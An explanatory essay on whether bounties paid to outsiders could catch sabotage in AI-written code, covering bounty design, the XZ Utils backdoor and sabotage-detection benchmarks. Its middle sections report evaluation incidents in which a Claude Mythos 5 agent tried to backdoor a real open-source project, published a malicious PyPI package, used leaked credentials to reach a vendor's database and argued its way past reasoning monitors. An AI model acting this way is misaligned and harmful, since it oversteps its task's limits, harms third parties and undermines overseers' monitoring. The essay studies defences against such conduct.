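# Paying outsiders to find sabotage in AI-written code

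## What would it mean to pay outsiders to find sabotage?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in an organisation's software. Such programmes emerged in the early 2000s, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and companies use them mostly to catch flaws that their own programmers introduced by accident. AI systems now write a large part of the code at the big technology companies, and they could also put harmful flaws into it on purpose. Paying outsiders to look for such flaws is one possible defence.

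Suppose a company that runs a payment service gives a job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little human help. The agent works for a few hours, edits forty files and runs the tests. An engineer skims the result and approves it. Six months and several hundred such jobs later, the company has reason to distrust the agent, perhaps because another user of the agent caught it doing something strange. The company now suspects that some of its own code may be deliberately harmful. It can't reread everything, so it offers money to anyone who can show where the harmful code is.

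The offer works only if someone finds the flaw and the company recognises the right answer among the wrong ones that the money attracts.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The share has risen since May. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing, reported 90% in October. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written news brief on an amended version of the filing, gives more than 90% for September.

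Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes programmers who no longer write any code themselves, though they were describing their own work, not their whole company's.

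Outside the leading laboratories, AI writes a smaller share of code, and nobody has measured that share well. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* relies on developers at more than 500 organisations, who estimated their own share in early 2026. A survey by the software company Sonar, also covered by EconoTimes, found 42% for 2025, but it included code that AI had "significantly assisted" as well as code it had generated. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, counts pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they enter a project. In an open-source project, that person is called a maintainer. Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

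None of these numbers measures how much code reaches users without a person having read it closely, which matters most for sabotage. The pace of work suggests that this amount is growing. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which is a lot more for the same people to check. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The brief from 金融界 gives a figure of 45 times for the third quarter, but the jump is so large that the two figures may not count the same thing.

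Anthropic has responded by having Claude do some of the checking, as an automated reviewer that reads each proposed change before it merges. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful against honest mistakes, but less reassuring if the worry is Claude itself, because the author and the reviewer may share the same fault. Outsiders can bring different habits and tools, though those who rely on Claude lose some of that advantage.

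### Accidents, sabotage and where sabotage comes from

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to do harm, whether or not it is deliberate. Sabotage is a flaw that the software's author, human or AI, put in on purpose. A backdoor is sabotage that gives someone hidden access or control.

Language models, like people, often write insecure code without any bad purpose. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) lists insecure output and models' vulnerability to attack and manipulation as separate risks. But sabotage can look identical to an accidental flaw. A missing password check, for example, looks the same whether the author forgot it or left it out deliberately.

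An ordinary bounty might not cover some kinds of sabotage. Suppose an agent writes the software that scores a safety test, and the scores come out slightly too good. An intruder gains nothing from that flaw, so it may fall outside the rules of a programme that pays for security holes. A company worried about its agents would still want to hear about it, and would have to write its rules to include it.

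Published work points to three ways in which an agent could come to sabotage code.

- Training could leave a model with aims of its own that conflict with those of the people it works for, and the model could damage their software in pursuit of those aims.
- Someone could corrupt the model before the company ever uses it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned training data and poisoned model files can lead coding agents into malicious activity.
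- A sound model could read a text that an attacker wrote to mislead it. OECD's *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation* (2025) summarises a warning from security researchers that such text can lead code assistants to insert backdoors.

The source of the sabotage affects how much a single find is worth. If the model has bad aims or someone has corrupted it, one confirmed case casts doubt on everything the model wrote, for every customer. If a poisoned web page misled a sound model, the damage may be limited to projects where the agent read that page. A payer who learns only that a flaw exists doesn't know which of these happened, and may need to keep the agent's working records to find out.

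### One report, from discovery to payment

A bounty involves a payer and a hunter. The payer is the organisation that offers the reward and judges the reports. The hunter is an outsider, human or AI-assisted, who looks for flaws in the hope of payment. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's programmes from the inside and describes a report's path in detail.

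The hunter starts with the published rules. For each programme, Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, sorted by the type of vulnerability and how bad its effects could be. Some hunters do this full-time, while others are academics or have jobs at other companies. In 2023 Google paid 632 hunters from 68 countries.

Suppose a hunter finds a way to read other people's files in a Google product and submits a report. The report then enters triage, where the payer checks reports, discards bad ones and ranks the rest. At Google, security engineers rate the quality of the report, the severity of the vulnerability and its likely impact. Most reports lead to no entry on a product team's list of bugs to fix. If hers passes triage, the engineers send the problem to the team responsible for the product. One report can produce several entries if the problem affects several products.

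The reviewers also check whether the problem is new. A duplicate, meaning a report of a flaw that someone else has already reported, usually earns nothing, however much work went into it. A report is valid if the payer confirms that the flaw is real and falls within the programme's rules. Google's reviewers then set the final sum. They may pay less than the table's maximum if an attack would work only in narrow conditions, and a well-written report can earn more than a poor one.

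The hunter bears nearly all the risk in this arrangement. As Wang and colleagues point out, no contract covers her time, and her income depends partly on luck and on whether there was a bug to find. She also has to trust the payer, who both judges her finding and owes her the money if it qualifies.

Google's engineers can confirm that the files are exposed without asking who wrote the faulty code or why. A company that wants to pay for sabotage could likewise pay for every serious flaw in the agent's code and have its own staff investigate the motive afterwards. Or it could pay only for flaws that the agent planted deliberately, but then the people triaging reports would have to judge intent, often with little to go on except the code. The first option looks far more workable, but it means paying for many ordinary mistakes in order to catch one deliberate flaw.

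### Five ways to pay

The open bounty is the best-known form. Anyone may take part, it has no end date, and it pays only for valid reports. Large companies run their own programmes, while smaller ones often use platforms such as Bugcrowd. Google paid out $17 million in 2025, and its largest single reward, for a vulnerability affecting Android devices in 2022, was $605,000, according to Computing. Because anyone can submit reports, some companies have received so many false AI-generated ones that they have suspended their programmes. Open bounties are also harder to use for finding sabotage, because many hunters test a finished product from the outside, while a search for deliberate flaws will often require the source code, which most companies keep private.

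An invitation-only bounty reduces junk reports and lets the payer share private code. The payer picks hunters with a good record, has them sign a confidentiality agreement and still pays per valid report. But fewer people search the code, and the bounty excludes strangers with unusual specialities whom nobody would have thought to invite.

With a fixed-fee audit, the company hires a team to examine a defined body of code for a set time and pays whether or not the team finds anything. This suits a search that may well find nothing. But an auditor who finds nothing earns as much as one who finds a backdoor, so the company relies on the auditor's reputation and diligence. A clean result is also hard to interpret, because the code may be sound or the team may have missed something.

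In a prize contest, the organisers set a deadline and divide a fixed sum of money among the hunters who find the most or the worst flaws. The contest focuses a lot of attention on one body of code for a few weeks. If the rules guarantee that the organisers will pay out the whole sum, hunters know that somebody will earn something. The contest does not cover changes made after the deadline, and an agent may change the code the next morning.

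The last form pays one group for planting flaws that escape notice and another for finding planted flaws. A planted flaw is one that the organisers of a test have put in the code so that they can count how often hunters find it. The organisers know how many flaws there were, which they can't know in any of the other forms. In an ordinary bounty, ten valid reports could mean that hunters found everything or that they found a tenth of it. However, the contest measures how good the hunters are and doesn't show whether a company's own code is clean. Whether the result applies to real sabotage depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble what an agent would do.

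The choice between these forms turns largely on the base rate, the share of all the code examined that is in fact sabotaged. A rough calculation shows why. A hunter's expected payment for searching one codebase is

*b × d × f × R*

where *b* is the chance that the codebase contains sabotage, *d* is the chance that the hunter finds it if it is there, *f* is the chance that the report comes in first and the payer accepts it, and *R* is the reward. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one codebase in a hundred contains sabotage, that *d* and *f* are both one half, and that the reward is $50,000. The expected payment is then $125. If a proper search takes $5,000 worth of the hunter's time, no sensible person would start. The reward would have to reach $2 million before the search broke even, more than three times the largest sum Google had paid as of 2022.

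The payer can also reward ordinary vulnerabilities, so that hunters earn something even when they find no sabotage. It can pay a fee for the search itself, as in an audit, or plant flaws in the code and pay hunters for finding them. If AI tools cut the cost of a search from $5,000 to $100, the same $50,000 reward would just about be worth pursuing. But these tools also make it easy to submit incorrect reports, which the payer has to read.

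No company appears to have tried any of this publicly. A search in December 2026 for a bounty on sabotage in AI-written code found only programmes for ordinary vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues name Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the AI companies that have launched new bounties in recent years. The bounties closest to this idea, such as OpenAI's safety bounty, cover misbehaviour by AI systems.

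## Who has caught planted code so far?

There is no sabotage bounty to study, so the evidence on who catches planted code comes from cases where nobody had offered a reward. In two cases from 2026, AI agents wrote the code during security tests that went wrong. The best-known case of a person planting code is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a small compression tool that most Linux systems include. An engineer found it in 2024.

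### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project whose developers were not involved in the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

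AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's long effort and included lesser steps, such as appealing against the suspension of a GitHub account, so there were fewer than 19 attempts to plant code.

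The test conditions were unusually permissive. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI deliberately gave them open internet access and turned off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI normally use to block hacking. No agent had to break out of its test environment to reach the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look as if the exercise had no permitted solution, although AISI notes that agents misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. The public can't use the models in this configuration. AISI has since stopped giving internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

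Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old bystander who had studied computer science at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the proposed change on GitHub and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays Demir's account to Reuters, reports that he began to doubt himself when the agent disputed his warning. He then ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and used Claude to help evaluate it, which convinced him that his warning had been right. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the change. While investigating, Demir also found a second trap that the agent had left in another project by the same developer.

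AISI gives the maintainer more of the credit, and mentions only that a member of the public had suspected the code and opened it safely. There is no sign that anyone had offered a reward. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reports in *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026) that Demir had applied for more than 20 internships without a satisfactory result and was contributing to open-source projects to improve his CV.

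AISI instead learned of the attack from its security monitoring, which on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious change, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

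Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI until AISI contacted him. He could show that the code was malicious without knowing anything about its author. AISI had the agent's records, so it could work out where the code came from and what the agent was trying to do. A bounty could divide the work the same way.

### A malicious package on PyPI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had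 left the internet connection open.

In one of the three incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the registry that hosts most Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it.

Those 15 probably belonged to security vendors rather than ordinary users. Anthropic's longer September study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concludes that all of them did. These vendors install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are safe. One vendor's scanner leaked its login details during the check, and the agent used them to get into the vendor's live database. So even a professional inspection of suspicious code did some damage, and a bounty would pass that risk on to its hunters.

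Automated systems therefore dealt with the package quickly, but its removal didn't alert Anthropic. The agent carried on, and was preparing another package when its session timed out. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so they were easy to find once somebody looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the activity themselves.

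The first review also missed a break-in from January. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August while assembling records for an outside investigation, in a set of runs that its search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

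Anthropic also checked which of its automated defences would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set of monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI case because they accepted Mythos 5's lengthy argument that its surroundings were simulated.

AISI's researchers had the same problem with their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated, and that models from other developers behaved similarly. They warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. A hunter who sees only the code can't be misled by the agent's reasoning, but she also misses any honest clues in that reasoning.

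One of Anthropic's experiments is relevant to whether hunters could usefully rely on the same model that wrote the code. The researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had seen during the PyPI run and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model without the run's history. These copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described results that way only about 1% of the time. The long run seems to have biased the model's judgement.

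This result and Demir's use of Claude are mildly encouraging for AI-assisted hunters, since a reviewer from the same family of models won't necessarily repeat the author's mistake. But the experiment concerns a bias that built up during one job, and a fresh copy of the model would still share any fault that came from training.

### XZ Utils

Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor was much more patient. An account in the name of Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021 and later became one of its maintainers. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, disclosed it on 29 March on oss-security, a mailing list for discussing flaws in open-source software.

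Freund found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test version of the Debian operating system were using a surprising amount of processor time. He measured a login attempt at about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He had also seen odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the symptoms to XZ Utils and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found that the problem was in the original project. He said in his message that he was not a security researcher.

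Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, and the US government's cybersecurity agency both issued warnings on the day of Freund's message, and the affected Linux distributions quickly went back to older versions of the tool. The backdoor had reached several test and fast-moving distributions, but not the main stable releases that most servers run. It might well have reached those too if Freund had ignored the half-second delay.

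Other professionals had seen one of the same symptoms, memory errors, but treated them as an ordinary bug, which is what nearly all such errors are. Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, wrote after the discovery that his team had worked with the backdoor's apparent author to fix the errors.

### Did money help?

Nobody won a prize in any of these cases, but much of the work that led to the discoveries was paid. Freund's employer paid him to work on a database, and that work led him to the backdoor. AISI pays its security staff to watch for unusual traffic. The companies that scanned the PyPI package make money by looking for malware. Demir is the clearest example of someone working for free, though he hoped his contributions would help him get a job.

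The package lasted an hour on PyPI and the XZ backdoor lasted five weeks after its release, but that difference doesn't show that professional searching works better than luck. Scanners exist to check new packages from unknown accounts, whereas XZ Utils was an established project and the backdoor came in an official release from one of its own maintainers.

Demir and Freund both found their first clue with almost no effort, because they were already working with the software for other reasons. They avoided the risk that a bounty hunter takes by starting a laborious search without any clue to follow.

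A reward might do more at the next stage, when someone has noticed something odd and must decide whether to pursue it. Freund investigated a short delay that many people would have put up with. Demir kept going after he had started to doubt himself. Jones's team fixed the errors and moved on, which was reasonable because they had no particular reason to suspect sabotage. A large standing reward for confirmed sabotage could give people in that position a reason to spend another day on the problem. These cases don't test that idea, but a bounty would have to accomplish much less here than if it had to get strangers to search everything from scratch.

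### How far the cases generalise

Planted code that nobody has caught leaves no case to study, so these stories, unlike a test with planted flaws, can't show what share gets caught. Anthropic's wider search offers a rough check on one set of records, because it found all four incidents that the company already knew about. If the search had only an even chance of spotting each one, it would have found all four one time in 16. But the result is less impressive because Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. The search also looked for signs that agents had reached the internet, and an agent can put a flaw into its employer's code without internet access.

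The incidents don't give us a base rate for sabotage either. When Anthropic recreated the kind of exercise behind the PyPI incident, with the only solution outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time, which is better but still high. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that newer models also began the attack from AISI's test far less often in replays. All these tests gave the model a hacking task, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would sabotage a payment system it was asked to improve.

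The incidents suggest that even without harmful aims, a corrupted model or a misleading text, an agent could plant harmful code simply because it looked like a way to get the job done. AISI concluded that the agent attacked the open-source project to finish the exercise, and Anthropic found no evidence in its own incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. A company might create a mild version of the same pressure by giving its coding agent a very hard task with a strict test that the result must pass.

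The AISI case differs from the situation a sabotage bounty would address mainly in the relationship between the code's author and its recipient. AISI's agent offered its code to maintainers who had never heard of it, and maintainers have good reason to be wary of strangers. A company that gives its own coding agent a job expects the code, and its engineers will mostly want to know whether it works. Demir was also able to read the proposed change because it was public. Few outsiders, if any, would see the same change inside a company.

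The XZ Utils backdoor is closer to the case of a coding agent at work. By 2024 the backdoor's author was a trusted maintainer who could publish releases, much as a company might trust an agent after several hundred successful jobs. Nobody is known to have caught the backdoor by reviewing the code before its release. Freund caught it because it slowed his logins, but many kinds of sabotage, such as leaving out a password check, wouldn't slow anything down.

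## How often are planted flaws found in experiments and contests?

Organisers who plant flaws know how many there are to find, so they can measure what share reviewers catch, which isn't possible in the real cases. It is also possible with code whose flaws researchers have already listed. Reviewers found around half of the flaws or fewer in most of the tests below, and 86% in the most successful one. Much of the difference comes from how the organisers made the flaws and how many people or systems searched for them.

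### Paid human reviewers

In an experiment reported in 2013, researchers hired 30 freelance developers to read the code of a small web application and look for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, all of common types, and none of the developers found all seven.

Developers with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate, so an invitation-only bounty may gain little from selecting hunters by years of experience. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so banning hunters who send in wrong reports could drive away some of the people who find the most real flaws.

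A later experiment tested whether a warning helps. Developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many of those who missed the flaw at first found it once the researchers told them it was there, but 60 participants still couldn't. A sabotage bounty would also act as a warning, but a weaker one, because the payer could only say that the code might contain sabotage.

### Sabotaged research code

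Auditing Sabotage Bench, released in April 2026, is the experiment closest to a search for sabotage by an AI. It uses nine machine-learning codebases that each reproduce the main finding of a research paper. Each has an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions that produce a different finding. The sabotage changes research results without giving anyone hidden access, so none of it is a backdoor. It is closer to the harm an agent could do by making a safety test's scores come out too good.

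Each auditor, human or AI, received a paper and a codebase that had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The humans had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code. They could use AI tools and received an audit written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Every auditor then gave a probability that the code was sabotaged and a ranked list of five proposed fixes.

The makers scored the probabilities by AUROC, which is the chance that the auditor gave a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase a higher probability than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. The makers scored the fixes by how often the auditor's first proposal, or any of the five, would have undone the sabotage. This measure is closer to what a bounty pays for, because a hunter has to point to a particular flaw.

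| Auditor | Who made the sabotage | AUROC | First fix right | Any of five fixes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best AI auditor | A human researcher | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| AI-assisted humans | A human researcher | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
| Best AI result | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

The humans' fixes were about as good as the AI's, so their lower AUROC doesn't mean that they were much worse at finding the sabotage. Their AUROC was lower partly because they used the probability scale differently from one another. One person's 60% could mean the same as another's 80%, which distorts the ranking when the researchers combine their answers. The humans also said that two hours was short and that they had relied heavily on AI to understand the code, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an expert could do alone in a week.

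The auditors often found suspicious code easily but struggled to tell whether it was sabotage, because research code is full of mistakes and odd decisions made in good faith. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the humans were generally too suspicious, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to give a low probability of sabotage even when it had proposed the right fix. In a bounty, a hunter who made Claude's mistake would find the flaw but decide that it wasn't worth reporting. Hunters who were too suspicious would leave the payer's triage staff to sort through false alarms, which would make up most of the reports if sabotage were much rarer than one codebase in two.

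Results also depended on the kind of flaw. When the sabotage was a formal error in the code or mathematics, Gemini's five proposed fixes nearly always included the right one. Auditors did noticeably worse when the sabotage was in the experiment's design, and on four of the sabotaged codebases every auditor succeeded less than 20% of the time. A backdoor in a payment service is probably more like a formal error, since the code either lets the wrong person in or it doesn't, but the benchmark didn't test that.

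Claude's sabotage was easier to locate than sabotage by humans, but the best AI auditor still missed more than a quarter of it with five guesses. Claude could try several ideas before settling on one, which an agent working under supervision might not be able to do.

Nine codebases are too few for differences of a few percentage points to mean much. Newer models have come out since the test, and its makers noticed AI auditors getting substantially better at catching formal errors during the project, so I would treat 42% as a lower bound for current AI auditors on this kind of task.

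### Backdoors in compiled programs

Most companies don't publish their source code, but many distribute compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers run. If hunters could find backdoors in these programs, the payer wouldn't have to show them the source. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested whether AI agents can do this. They planted backdoors in several open-source network programs, compiled the programs and gave agents standard tools for analysing machine code. In most tasks, an agent had to give the backdoor's exact location.

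The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily. In one case Claude found the right part of the program and the suspicious instruction, but explained it away as a normal feature. The engineers who fixed the memory errors in XZ Utils had made a similar mistake, treating a symptom of the backdoor as an ordinary bug.

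The models also reported backdoors in 28% of their attempts on clean programs, but this rate varied widely between models. In the results on Quesma's benchmark website, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs. Someone paying for reports would much prefer the first model's. Still, zero false alarms in a benchmark of 33 tasks is weak evidence about thousands of real programs.

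Models have improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 21%, less than half of what the leading models scored a year later. The list of models stops in early 2026, so today's best would probably score higher.

### Contests that set builders against breakers

Experiments like these are limited to the people the researchers recruit and the time their budget covers. A contest can attract far more effort for the same money, but its rules have to stop people from winning in useless ways.

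Parker, Hicks and colleagues ran a contest three times in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all, and describe it in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2020). Teams first had about two weeks to write a program to a specification, such as the software for a bank and its cash machines. Breakers then had two weeks to find flaws in other teams' programs, with full access to the source code. Finally, the builders fixed the reported flaws.

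A builder earned points for a program that was correct and fast, and lost points for every distinct flaw that others found in it. A breaker earned the points that the builder lost. An exploitable security hole was worth four times as much as an ordinary bug. If several teams found the same flaw, they shared the points equally.

Splitting the reward among everyone who finds a flaw removes some of the rush created by paying only the first finder, and it still gives hunters a reason to look for flaws that others are likely to miss. The total paid for each flaw also stays the same however many people find it. But splitting would be easy to abuse in an open bounty. If two people found a flaw, one could submit it again under a second name and collect two thirds of the reward instead of half.

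Parker and colleagues also wanted to discourage collusion. Two breakers who swapped findings would only dilute each other's points, and a builder who revealed a flaw to a friendly breaker would lose as much as the breaker gained. But if a sabotage contest paid hunters more for finding a flaw than it took from the person who planted it, the two could profit by colluding and sharing the difference.

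Judging was mostly automatic. A breaker had to submit a test that demonstrated the flaw, and the organisers' software ran it against both the target and a reference program known to follow the specification. The report counted if the reference program passed and the target failed. Breakers submitted more than 20,000 tests in the first contest, which one full-time organiser and two part-time judges could handle. A company worried about its coding agent would rarely have a reference program, and if it did, it could run that program instead of the agent's code.

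The contest also counted several of the breakers' tests as one flaw if a single small fix by the builder stopped them all from working. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 programs from the contests. According to TechBeacon's *3 application security fundamentals every developer should know*, the 866 successful attacks on those programs came from only 182 vulnerabilities, almost five attacks for each one.

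Teams that had also built a qualifying program found significantly more security bugs than teams that only looked for bugs, and larger teams found more than smaller ones. It may therefore help to hire bug hunters who have written similar software. The contest can't give a detection rate because the flaws were the builders' accidental mistakes, and nobody knew how many there were.

The Underhanded C Contest rewarded entrants for writing short C programs that looked innocent but secretly did something harmful. Underhanded C Contest (2015) sets out the rules for the eighth edition, which was open for three months and had a prize of $1,000. The judges gave more points to code that was short and readable, and to flaws that would pass for an innocent mistake if someone found them. Entrants explained the trick in a separate file so that the judges could look at the code first without knowing it.

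Linus Åkesson, a programmer from Sweden, won the contest described in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The organiser, Scott Craver, praised his entry as looking "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". This confirms that a skilled person will write convincing sabotage for a small prize and some recognition. The contest doesn't measure how often such sabotage would get past a reviewer, because it had no hunters and the judges knew that every entry contained something harmful.

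The rule about innocent mistakes is a problem for anyone who wants to pay only for deliberate sabotage. Åkesson's intent was certain because he had explained it in writing, which a real saboteur wouldn't do.

Neither contest pays one group to plant flaws and another to find them, but their rules would combine quite well. The planters could give the organisers a sealed explanation of each flaw, as in the Underhanded C Contest, and the hunters could share points, as in Build It, Break It, Fix It.

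### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest with planted flaws, the AI Cyber Challenge, used only AI systems to find them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2025, after a semifinal cut the field from 42 teams to seven. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' data and the teams' code. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, on versions of real open-source software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

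The organisers made most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities but changing them enough that a language model couldn't remember the answer from its training. Some tasks required searching a whole project, and others pointed to a recent change. Eight of the 48 scored tasks contained no planted flaw, although a system could still find real ones there.

A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw by supplying an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and up to six for a patch that repaired the flaw. It earned another point for correctly judging a bug report from the organisers. Linking the proof, patch and report for the same flaw earned up to seven more, but a wrong link lost points. Most rewards fell to half their value by the deadline, to encourage speed.

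Wrong answers also reduced the score for a task. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These penalties decided second place. Theori, a security company, had more points than its rival Trail of Bits before the penalties and finished 8.7 points behind it afterwards. Second prize was $3 million and third prize was $1.5 million, so the penalties cost Theori $1.5 million. In an open bounty, a hunter who submits a wrong report usually loses only the time it took to write.

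#### What the systems found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%.

The seven teams together found 86% of the planted flaws, but a company that hired only one of them would get a lower rate. Trail of Bits, which came second, found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big in DARPA’s Artificial Intelligence*. Those 28 flaws are 44% of the total, close to the rates in the sabotage and backdoor benchmarks.

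This is the best evidence here for paying a crowd. If ten hunters each have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them finds it. But their chances aren't independent if they all use the same model and miss the same things. The seven teams had built very different systems. Ten strangers who paste code into the same chatbot might find little more than one of them would.

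The overall rate also makes the task look harder than it was. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes, could find 34 of the 63 flaws when they helped it by pointing it at the right parts of each program. The organisers had made some flaws easy to find because they wanted to test how well the systems could patch them.

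The other 29 flaws are a better test of what AI adds. The teams found 22 of them (76%), but 15 of those 22 were in tasks that specified which recent change to examine. The changes that contained planted flaws were at most about 1,400 lines long, while the largest project had 4.9 million lines. A company usually has a record of which changes its coding agent made, so it could also tell hunters where to look. But if the agent writes nearly all of the code, the record won't narrow the search much.

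Some flaws were missed because the systems broke down. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final, and others ran out of disk space or failed to start on unusual projects. A human hunter would have restarted the system. On the other hand, the contest only counted flaws that a system could prove by making the program misbehave in a way software can recognise. A missing password check, for example, lets the wrong person in without causing a crash. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors, but some of those had obvious labels that a saboteur would leave out.

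Patching was less reliable than finding. Zhang and colleagues separately gave Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, proof of each flaw and asked it for a repair. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did. A hunter's patch therefore needs a proper review even if it passes every test, particularly when the agent that wrote the tests may also have planted the flaw.

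#### What it cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and contrasted it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the cost of each successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a link between them. Several teams could also succeed with the same flaw, so the comparison with bounties is misleading.

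The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. Including the 18 real vulnerabilities that DARPA says they also found lowers the figure to about $5,000. These sums leave out two years of development and millions of dollars in prizes. They also include a lot of duplicated work, which is normal in a bounty too, but there the hunters bear the expense.

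The systems also found real vulnerabilities, so they could do more than solve puzzles the organisers had set. Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects, and every team found at least one. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software, with a limit of $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more by the time this ended in March 2026. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, it paid about $17,000 for each of the 83.

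### Estimating what the hunters missed

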